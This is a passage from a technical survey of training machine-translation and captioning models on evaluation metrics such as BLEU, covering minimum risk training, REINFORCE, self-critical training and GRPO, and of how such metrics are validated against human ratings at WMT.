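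For large networks, $|\Pi|$ is too big for the bound to be informative. A network with 200 million parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{3.2\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, whose natural logarithm is about 2.2 billion. With the 36 million sentence pairs that Google used for English to French, the right-hand side is over 120, while the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. Networks evidently learn from much less data than bounds based on counting settings would require, but the theorem doesn't explain how.

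If the model cannot represent the true distribution, length matters again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that next-word training can then produce sequences that get worse as they get longer. For algorithms that run in reasonable time, the error due to the model's limitations can grow in proportion to length. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) notes that this growth depends on how error is measured. It applies to the squared Hellinger distance, which isn't the quantity that cross-entropy training minimizes.

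Classical consistency theory does not cover such limited models, because its minima run over all possible functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, calls it "not relevant" to learning with a restricted class $\mathcal H$, and proves bounds that compare a model $h$ with the best member of its own class. These $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds have the form

$$R_L(h) - R_L^*(\mathcal H) + M_L(\mathcal H) \le \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal H) + M_\Phi(\mathcal H)\big).$$

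The minimizability gaps $M_L$ and $M_\Phi$ are each the difference between the loss of the best single model in the class and the average loss from picking the best model separately for every input. For classification, *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves that when these gaps are zero, a model whose cross-entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class has an error rate within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. Zhong shows that broad families of smooth losses have the same square-root rate. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) avoids this rate, including for structured outputs, by using a smooth loss with a linear central part, so that the target loss shrinks in proportion to the surrogate loss.

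Both results still require a class that treats all outputs alike and can give any of them any score. For ranking, several losses are consistent over all functions, but *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) reports that general ranking losses have no meaningful $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds when the class consists of linear models or neural networks.

When the set of reachable models is limited, the one with the lowest cross-entropy can also score worse on the metric. In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose training can reach only two models. Model 1 assigns the outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Model 2 assigns 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01. The expected cross-entropy is 1.17 nats for Model 1 and 2.34 for Model 2, so ordinary training selects Model 1. But minimum Bayes risk decoding outputs A with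 Model 1 and B with Model 2, and the true expected score is 0.46 for A and 0.58 for B. Minimum risk training, which optimizes the expected score of the model's own samples, would select Model 2, whose samples average 0.568 against 0.508 for Model 1.

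## Training directly on the metric

Developers of translation software optimized BLEU directly about a decade before neural networks became standard. The phrase-based systems of the 2000s scored each candidate translation $e$ of a sentence $f$ with a weighted sum, $\sum_m \lambda_m h_m(e,f)$, and output the candidate with the highest sum. Each feature $h_m$ was a number such as the candidate's length or its log-probability under a language model. Developers built the models behind the features first, then set the weights $\lambda_m$, of which there were often a dozen or so. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) proposed choosing the weights whose output scores best on the metric.

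Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the search. The program translates a development set and keeps a list of the most probable candidates for each sentence. It then picks a direction $d$ and asks how far to move the weights along it. After a move of size $\gamma$, a candidate's score is

$$\sum_m (\lambda_m + \gamma d_m)\, h_m(e,f) = a + \gamma b,$$

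which is a straight line in $\gamma$. At each $\gamma$ the system outputs the candidate whose line is highest, so its output changes only where two lines cross.

Suppose the lines for one sentence are $3 - \gamma$, $2$ and $\gamma - 1$, and the three candidates have metric scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The system outputs the first candidate up to $\gamma = 1$, the second up to $\gamma = 3$ and the third after that. For a second sentence, the output switches at $\gamma = 2$ from a candidate that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.7. The two scores sum to 0.8 below $\gamma = 1$, 1.1 between 1 and 2, 1.3 between 2 and 3, and 1.1 above 3. Any value between 2 and 3 is therefore optimal in this direction. With BLEU, the program adds up n-gram counts instead of sentence scores, so it can optimize the score of the whole corpus.

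After each round, the program translates the development set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists and repeats the search until nothing changes. Without this step, the weights could suit the listed candidates but still favor a terrible translation missing from the lists. Macherey and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the lists with lattices, graphs that store a huge number of candidates compactly. They proved that the number of different top-scoring candidates along any line is at most the number of arcs in the graph.

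The search is exact along each line but can still stop at a poor local optimum, where no single direction improves the score. *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* gives an algorithm that finds the best weights overall for fixed candidate lists, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

This approach doesn't work for neural networks, which have millions of parameters and whose scores aren't linear in any of them. Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models*, had already proposed a smoother target for the older log-linear systems. They minimized the expected loss over a distribution of candidates and gradually sharpened the distribution until nearly all its weight was on the top candidate.

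### Minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues brought the expected loss to neural translation. Let $\Delta(y, y^{(s)})$ be the loss for producing $y$ when the reference for source sentence $x^{(s)}$ is $y^{(s)}$. They mostly used minus the smoothed sentence-level BLEU. The risk is the average loss of the model's own translations:

$$\mathcal R(\theta) = \sum_s \sum_y P(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)\, \Delta(y, y^{(s)}).$$

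They illustrate it with a sentence that has only three possible translations, and four models that assign them different probabilities:

| Candidate | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y_1$ | -1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $y_2$ | -0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $y_3$ | -0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | -0.50 | -0.61 | -0.71 | -0.83 |

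Model 1 ranks the candidates from worst to best, and its risk is $0.2 \times (-1.0) + 0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.50$. Model 2 gives less probability to the worst candidate, $y_2$, and more to the other two, which lowers the risk to -0.61. Model 3 ranks the candidates correctly and has a risk of -0.71. Model 4 also does, but it gives more probability to the best candidate, so its risk is -0.83. The lowest possible risk is -1.0, for a model that always produces $y_1$.

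Unlike cross-entropy, the risk depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. If $y_1$ is the reference and has probability 0.2, the cross-entropy is 1.61 nats wherever the other 0.8 goes. The risk is -0.60 if all of that 0.8 goes to $y_3$ and -0.44 if it all goes to $y_2$.

The risk also has a useful gradient, although BLEU does not. For one source sentence, and leaving out $x$ and the reference to shorten the notation,

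$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal R = \sum_y \Delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta P(y) = \sum_y P(y)\, \Delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y) = \mathbb E_{y \sim P}\big[\Delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y)\big].$$

The middle step uses $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$. The parameters affect the probability of each text but not the score of a completed text, so $\Delta(y)$ is just a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. That number could come from a human rater or from a program whose code is unknown.

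In the earlier example, "approved" had a probability of 0.51 and "passed" had 0.49. Raising 0.51 to 0.52 leaves the most probable output and its BLEU unchanged, but it raises the expected BLEU of a sampled output by $0.01 \times (88.2 - 52.5)$, or about 0.36 points, so the optimizer has a nonzero gradient to follow.

Because the risk is a weighted average of losses, a model that can represent any distribution minimizes it by giving all the probability to the output with the lowest expected loss. In the previous section's three-output example, that means always producing B or C, the outputs that minimum Bayes risk decoding would choose. Cross-entropy training would instead push the probabilities of the three outputs toward 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training on the risk should therefore make a model's output less varied, whether or not the text improves.

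### Sampled candidates and sharpness

The sum in the risk runs over every possible translation, which nobody can compute. Shen and colleagues replace it with a sum over a small set $S$, which contains the reference and up to 100 translations sampled from the model, without duplicates. More than 100 samples did not help significantly. They rescale the probabilities within the set:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y')^\alpha}.$$

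The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharp this distribution is. Whole sentences differ enormously in probability. If one candidate has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and another $10^{-9}$, then with $\alpha = 1$ the first has 10,000 times the weight of the second, and the second hardly matters. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Neubig, 2016) uses $\alpha = 0.005$, following Shen and colleagues, which reduces the ratio to about 1.05.

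Differentiating the sampled risk gives

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde{\mathcal R} = \alpha\, \mathbb E_{y \sim Q}\big[(\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y)\big],$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average loss in the set under $Q$. Training therefore raises the probability of candidates that beat the set's average and lowers that of the rest. The factor $\alpha$ in front means that a very small exponent also makes the updates very small, so developers have to tune it.

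This procedure only approximates minimum risk training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) prove with a counterexample that it can converge to the wrong parameters. Their model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5, and produces outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With two samples per step, the sampled method converges to about 0.295 instead. The rescaling causes the error, because a ratio of sampled quantities doesn't average to the true ratio.

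In this example, the error lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to 0.5605. Choshen and colleagues point out that a different parameterization can put the two parameter values arbitrarily far apart, but a large gap between parameters doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of reward. Their result does remove the theoretical guarantee, so support for the sampled method has to come from experiments. Shen and colleagues, for instance, report higher BLEU on all three language pairs they tried.

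Some of the gain may come simply from longer output. Neubig's models trained on cross-entropy produced Japanese-to-English translations that were about 10% too short. Averaged over his seven single models, minimum risk training raised BLEU from 23.5 to 26.1 and mostly corrected the length. But adding a fixed, hand-set bonus for each word at decoding time raised the cross-entropy models to 25.2, about two thirds of the improvement from minimum risk training.

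### REINFORCE and baselines

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates the same gradient without rescaling anything. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Here the model is the *policy*, each word is an action, and the metric score $r(y)$ of the finished text is the reward. If $r(y) = -\Delta(y)$, the expected reward is minus the risk, so maximizing one minimizes the other. The derivation above then gives the policy gradient:

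$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E_{y \sim P}[r(y)] = \mathbb E_{y \sim P}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y)\big] \approx r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y), \quad y \sim P.$$

The approximation on the right uses a single sampled translation. At each step, the program samples a translation, scores it against the reference, and changes the parameters in proportion to the score to make that translation more probable. Cross-entropy training takes the same kind of step, with the reference in place of the sampled translation and a weight of 1 in place of the score.

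A single sample gives a very noisy estimate. BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE never lowers the probability of a translation because it was bad. It only raises good translations more than bad ones, and the bad ones lose out over many samples because probabilities must sum to 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a typical reward, and use $r(y) - b$ as the weight. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled text:

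$$\mathbb E_{y \sim P}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta P(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Model 1 in the table above shows how much noise a baseline can remove. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each candidate, called a logit, and converts the three logits to probabilities with the softmax function. The rewards are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, and their average under Model 1 is 0.5. For each text that the program might sample, this is the estimated gradient for the logit of $y_2$, the worst candidate:

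| Sampled text | Probability | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y_1$ | 0.2 | -0.50 | -0.25 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5 | +0.15 | -0.10 |
| $y_3$ | 0.3 | -0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | -0.10 | -0.10 |
| Variance | | 0.070 | 0.0075 |

Both versions push $y_2$ down by the same amount on average. But the baseline makes the variance about nine times smaller and eliminates steps that push the worst candidate up, which make up half of all steps without it.

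### Starting points and schedules

Neither method works from a random start. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that there are so many possible texts that a random policy has practically no chance of finding one that scores well. If every sample has a reward of zero, every update is zero too. Developers therefore train a model on cross-entropy first and switch to the metric afterwards, so the model still learns mostly from the surrogate loss.

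Ranzato and colleagues switched gradually from cross-entropy to REINFORCE with a method called MIXER. After ordinary training, the model learns the first $T - \Delta$ words of each $T$-word sequence with cross-entropy and the last $\Delta$ words with REINFORCE. After some passes through the data, REINFORCE covers the last $2\Delta$ words, and so on until it covers the whole sequence. The model therefore starts by completing mostly correct sentences, which gives its samples a reasonable chance of a good score.

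Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, found MIXER very sensitive to the details of this schedule. They blamed its assumption that every word in a caption deserves the same reward. They instead estimated the value of each word separately, by sampling several ways of finishing the caption after that word and averaging their scores. This let them switch to the metric for all the words at once, and training took only about twice as long as with cross-entropy. They also trained a small network to predict the reward, as a baseline.

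Rennie and colleagues found a simpler baseline. In their method, self-critical training, the current model generates a second caption by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, and the score of that caption is the baseline. Training makes sampled captions more probable if they score above the baseline and less probable if they score below it. The method requires no second network, and it compares samples with the output users would get. On the COCO photographs, it reached a CIDEr score of 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER and 90.9 for cross-entropy with greedy decoding. Rennie and colleagues had used MIXER's gradual schedule for some of their models but later concluded that it made little or no difference on this task.

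Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, dropped the greedy caption as well. The program samples several captions for each image, and the baseline for each one is the average score of the others. Luo reports better results at no extra cost. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average of the whole group, including the caption being scored. Strictly, this breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled text. But for $k$ independent samples,

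$$r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j r_j = \frac{k-1}{k}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\Big),$$

so the only effect is to make every update slightly smaller.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common way to train large language models, builds on the same idea. It samples a group of outputs for each input and gives output $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}.$$

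Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) limits how far a single round of updates can change the model's probabilities. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) applies GRPO to captions as an alternative to self-critical training.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Four captions with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 have weights of about -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four captions with scores of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 have the same weights, although the best and worst differ by only 0.04. GRPO therefore gives more weight to inputs with similar scores than a method that maximizes the plain expected score would. If the small differences are mostly noise in the metric, GRPO amplifies that noise.

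Many developers also keep some cross-entropy in the loss. This can make summaries more readable, according to *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018).

### What the policy gradient guarantees

If the program samples from the model's exact distribution, REINFORCE's gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is the true gradient of the expected reward. Choshen and colleagues note that under broad conditions the method therefore converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Common shortcuts can remove this guarantee. For example, *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* takes its captions from beam search, which doesn't sample from the model's distribution. Choshen and colleagues also advise against gradient clipping, which caps large updates and so biases their average.

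A stationary point can be far from the best solution. With one logit per candidate, the gradient of the expected reward for candidate $i$ is

$$P(y_i)\,\big(r(y_i) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the expected reward. For $y_1$, the best candidate, this is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ under Model 1. Now suppose a model gives $y_2$ a probability of 0.998 and each of the others 0.001. The expected reward is only 0.30, so there is much more to gain, but the gradient for $y_1$ is 0.0007, about 140 times smaller than before. A model that is confidently wrong is almost at a stationary point.

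The same factor $P(y_i)$ limits exploration. A text with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples, and until it is sampled, its score can't affect the gradient estimate. Lowering the variance doesn't solve this, because such a text contributes very little even to the exact gradient.

Choshen and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation of a single word choice. They took starting probabilities for 30,715 vocabulary entries from a trained Transformer. One target entry had a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable entries had a reward of 1, and all others had 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the target the most probable entry only if it had started in second place. When the target had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, their estimate of the length of real training. Sampled minimum risk training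 with 20 samples had similar trouble when the target started in third place or lower.

This matters for real systems because, when a model's first choice isn't the reference word, the reference word ranks fourth or lower about half the time. But the simulation probably exaggerates the difficulty because it treats each word choice separately. A real network shares its parameters across all sentences, so what it learns in one context can raise a word's rank in another.

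### Training with a constant reward

If REINFORCE can only reorder the top few words, its reported gains in BLEU need an explanation. Choshen and colleagues tested whether the reward caused them. They trained a German-to-English Transformer on cross-entropy, then continued with REINFORCE on sentences from the same training data, using one sample at a time and BLEU as the reward. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

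A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its expected gradient is zero. Choshen and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from sharper distributions, which they call the peakiness effect. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With a constant reward, nine updates out of ten raise the logit of the first word a little, and one in ten lowers it by nine times as much. These changes cancel out in the long run, but training visits most contexts only a few times, so in most of them the probable word gains. In the version trained on BLEU, the average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Earlier research had found that sharpening a model's distribution can improve its measured quality without reinforcement learning.

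Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disagreed. They suspected that there was little left to learn from sentences the model had already trained on. They therefore compared two German-to-English starting models. One had already trained on IWSLT14, a set of about 160,000 sentence pairs from talks. The other had trained on WMT15, a larger collection from other sources, and had to adapt to the talks. Both then received rewards on the IWSLT14 training sentences. These are the BLEU scores on the IWSLT14 test set with a beam of 5, averaged over three runs for the reward-based methods:

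| Further training | Already trained on talks | New to talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward barely improved scores in either setting. For the model new to talks, it lowered scores at the usual learning rate, and the table evidently repeats the unchanged model's score. At a tenth of that rate, the average gain was 0.09 BLEU. Informative rewards raised scores by up to 4.5 points with the policy gradient, after some tuning of sample diversity, and 6.7 with minimum risk training.

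Kiegeland and Kreutzer also measured sharpness directly. For the model that was new to talks, the constant reward raised the average probability of the top word by 0.52, and the BLEU reward raised it by 0.40. Yet the probability of the reference word fell by 0.12 with the constant reward and rose by 0.10 with BLEU, so sharpening alone cannot explain the gains in this setting. They found that sampling more varied outputs during training helped move reference words up from the lowest ranks but didn't always improve BLEU.

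The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found only small gains when the model had already trained on the same data, and Choshen and colleagues did not test adaptation to new material. On familiar data, the constant reward added 0.41 points in one experiment and 0.01 in the other, a difference that remains unexplained. The systems differed in size, data and how they assigned rewards to words, and any of these could be responsible.

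The constant-reward gain is also specific to plain REINFORCE. Self-critical training, GRPO and sampled minimum risk training all subtract a reward that the model has just earned, so if every output has the same reward, the difference is zero and the model doesn't change. In the experiments of Choshen and colleagues, subtracting a constant to bring the expected reward to zero stopped the learning, which they took as a sign that the reward wasn't causing the gains. But when Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average, the model that hadn't been trained on talks gained almost two more points. On balance, the reward clearly matters when there is something new to learn from it, while a gain of half a point on familiar data might have little to do with the metric.

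In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's table, the model not previously trained on talks reached its highest BLEU, 29.38, with cross-entropy training on the references. That was over two points more than the best method that trained on BLEU. The researchers weren't trying to beat cross-entropy, since they wanted to imitate a situation in which users rate translations but nobody supplies references. When references for the new material exist, training on the surrogate loss can raise the metric further than training on the metric does, because a reference gives the model every correct word, while a reward is one number for a whole sentence.

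## How the step from metric to human rating is tested

The gains in the previous section were in BLEU or CIDEr. To find out whether a higher score means better text, researchers validate the metric. They collect outputs from many systems, have people rate them, score the same outputs with the metric, and measure how well the ratings and scores agree. BLEU's inventors did this in 2002 with a small set of machine and human translations. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) credits a series of contests that began in the 2000s with making this validation a yearly routine in translation research.

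Agreement *per system* means that the metric ranks whole systems as people do. Agreement *per sentence* means that it picks the better of two translations of the same sentence. A simple model shows why the two can differ. Let $h_{ij}$ be the human rating of system $i$'s translation of sentence $j$, expressed in the metric's units, and suppose the metric's score is

$$m_{ij} = h_{ij} + b_i + e_{ij},$$

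where $b_i$ is the metric's bias for or against system $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is a random error that averages zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the metric is nearly useless for comparing two translations of one sentence. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, the error shrinks to about 0.6 points, and the metric may rank systems well. But a bias of 2 points remains 2 points however many sentences the researchers add. Validation per system is therefore mostly a test of how much $b_i$ varies among the systems in the sample.

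Developers who train on a metric also need it to agree with human ratings on individual sentences, because self-critical training and GRPO compare outputs for the same input. Gehrmann makes this point about methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Random errors in the metric partly cancel over many training updates, but a bias toward one kind of text pushes every update in the same direction.

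### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

The largest regular test of metrics against human ratings takes place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The 2025 round covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems each (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two, they only marked errors, and a formula subtracted one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

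The measure of agreement per system is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value $p^H$, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and around 0.5 if the ratings don't separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^A$, and the pair contributes

$$1 - |p^H - p^A|.$$

If $p^H = 0.45$ and $p^A = 0.55$, the metric and the raters order the two systems differently, but the pair still contributes 0.90 because neither the ratings nor the metric scores give real evidence of a difference. If the raters see a clear difference and the metric's result is random, the pair contributes 0.5 on average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call the measure a heuristic because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. Lavie and colleagues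 also tried plain pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, and got nearly the same results.

Agreement per sentence is the share of pairs of translations of the same source text that the metric orders as the raters did, with ties counting as a possible answer. In 2025 the "sentences" were mostly longer, paragraph-like segments. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

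| Metric | Per system | Per system, without systems likely tuned on metrics | Per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, COMET22 is a version of COMET, and GPT-4.1 is a general language model that the organizers prompted for a rating without showing it the reference. The last two rows are baselines that were deliberately given too little information. The baseline given only the source has to score all translations of the same source equally, so its 0.193 should be the share of pairs that the raters tied. A metric that ordered each pair at random and never predicted a tie would then score about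 0.40. BLEU's 0.543 is better than that, but only 0.05 better than the baseline given neither the source nor the reference.

BLEU also outscored COMET22, which surprised the organizers because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They point out that the texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and that the languages were more varied. The translation systems also explain part of the result, because some developers had tuned theirs on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The metric and the raters were the same, so the increase came entirely from changing which systems were included.

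BLEU's figure barely changed, but this isn't evidence that BLEU stays reliable when systems are tuned on it. Lavie and colleagues think modern developers are unlikely to tune systems on BLEU, so the sample probably contained few that were.

BLEU's agreement with human rankings can also change with the kind of text. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models on passages from the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. BLEU's ranking had a Kendall's $\tau$ below 0.1 with the human ranking, where $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on fewer than 55% of the pairs, compared with 77% at WMT25. Eight models make only 28 pairs, so the estimate is rough, but only a large error would bring it near the WMT25 figure.

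Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a BLEU difference must be to predict a difference in human ratings. A gap of 0.87 points between two systems had an 80% chance of being statistically significant in BLEU, but the gap had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly in the same direction. In the experiments described earlier, label smoothing, Google's reward training and a constant reward each added less than one point. The 3.0-point cutoff comes from comparisons between very different systems, though. Two versions of one model may have more similar biases, so a smaller gap between them could be meaningful.

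The 2026 round took place in October. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), it kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems but switched to a correlation for single segments, which compares the difference between the metric's scores for two translations of the same text with the difference between the raters' scores. Judging by the title of the organizers' paper in Machine Translate's *WMT26* program, the main finding is that compact open models are competitive as evaluators.

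### How one system can produce a high correlation

Older validations usually reported Pearson's correlation $r$, which measures how closely the points on a graph of metric scores against human ratings follow a straight line. Lavie and colleagues avoid it partly because outliers can distort it, a problem that Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn had documented for translation metrics in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). Suppose five systems have these scores:

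| System | Human rating | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 32 |
| B | 72 | 30 |
| C | 74 | 33 |
| D | 76 | 31 |
| E | 40 | 15 |

The correlation between BLEU and human rating is exactly zero among the first four systems. Adding E, which scores very badly on both, raises it to 0.98, but BLEU still doesn't help anyone choose among the other four, which are the ones worth using. Pairwise accuracy is harder to inflate. It rises from 0.5 for the first four systems, where BLEU orders three of the six pairs correctly, to 0.7 for all five.

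An outlier can also lower a correlation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) described systems that people ranked above competitors with higher BLEU scores. One such system in a small sample can make a metric look worthless, even if the metric ranks all the others correctly. In both cases the correlation depends on the systems tested as well as the metric, and a reader who knows only the correlation can't separate the two effects.

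### The reference

An overlap metric's score also depends on who wrote the reference. If the translator in the first section's example had written "passed" instead of "approved", the candidates with those two verbs would have swapped their scores of 52.5 and 88.2.

Such accidents largely cancel out over a whole test set, but the effect of poor references does not. At WMT25, raters scored the references as well as the systems' outputs. The reference alone ranked first in five language pairs. In English to Russian it ranked between 9th and 11th out of 19, and it did similarly badly in English to Chinese and Czech to German. BLEU's system-level agreement with raters was 0.151 lower in the pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones.

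These groups contain different languages, which could explain some of the drop, but the poor references are the more likely cause. If the languages with poor references were harder to evaluate, metrics that don't use a reference should also have done worse on them. Instead, several did better, by up to 0.201.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argued that even correct references can bias BLEU, because human translators often stay close to the wording and structure of the source. BLEU then scores systems that do the same above systems that write more naturally. When linguists paraphrased the references as freely as they could, BLEU agreed better with human ratings. The formula had not changed, so part of the problem researchers had blamed on BLEU came from the references.

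Before 2026, translators wrote the references from scratch. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced references that people make by correcting machine translations or that programs generate and select. A corrected translation usually keeps much of the draft's wording, so an overlap metric would probably favor the system that produced the draft and any other system that produces similar wording.

### What a random sample of ratings can guarantee

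The theorems about surrogate losses don't extend to this step, because human judgment has no known formula. Even if we treat quality as an unknown function of the text, we can't infer the quality of unrated texts from that of rated ones without further assumptions.

Something can still be proved about this step. If the system is fixed and the rated sentences are a random sample, probability theory limits how far the sample's average rating is likely to be from the average over all sentences. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 500 independent ratings on Google's scale from 0 to 6 has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.37 of the true average. The proof makes no assumption about why raters give the scores they do.

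Automatic scores can make such an estimate more precise. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Gao and colleagues adapt it to comparisons between two translation systems. (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had used a similar correction in 2018 to estimate the quality of a single system.) Suppose people have rated both systems' translations of $L$ sentences, and the metric has also scored another $U$ sentences without ratings. For sentence $j$, let $z_j$ be the difference between the two human ratings and $g_j$ the difference between the two metric scores. The estimate of the true average difference in human ratings is

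$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \big(z_j - \lambda g_j\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the metric gets. Say the metric puts System 1 ahead by 4 points on the unrated sentences. On the rated ones it puts System 1 ahead by 5 points, but people put it ahead by only 1. The metric evidently exaggerates the lead by about 4 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $4 + (1 - 5) = 0$.

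For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased however bad the metric is. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the average of $\lambda g_j$ is the same in each, and the two terms cancel:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\delta] = \lambda\,\mathbb E[g] + \mathbb E[z] - \lambda\,\mathbb E[g] = \mathbb E[z].$$

The metric's quality affects only the precision. With the best $\lambda$ and many more unrated sentences than rated ones, the variance is lower than with human ratings alone by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $z_j$ and $g_j$. The number of human ratings needed falls by the same fraction, so a metric with $\rho = 0.4$ saves about 16% of them. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and people rate 200 sentences, this metric shrinks the 95% confidence interval only from ±2.8 to ±2.5. Because $\rho$ is squared, a negative correlation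 reduces the variance as much as a positive one of the same size.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets by hiding most of the human ratings and checking whether the intervals contained the true difference. When they used only GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a rating, the 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time, because the many automatic scores made the intervals very narrow around a biased estimate. Correcting the estimate with human ratings brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX, a metric trained on human ratings.

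Even here, the guarantee is limited because developers have to estimate $\lambda$ from the same small sample. In simulations with few rated sentences, the usual test produced too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for such cases, which avoids this problem but assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

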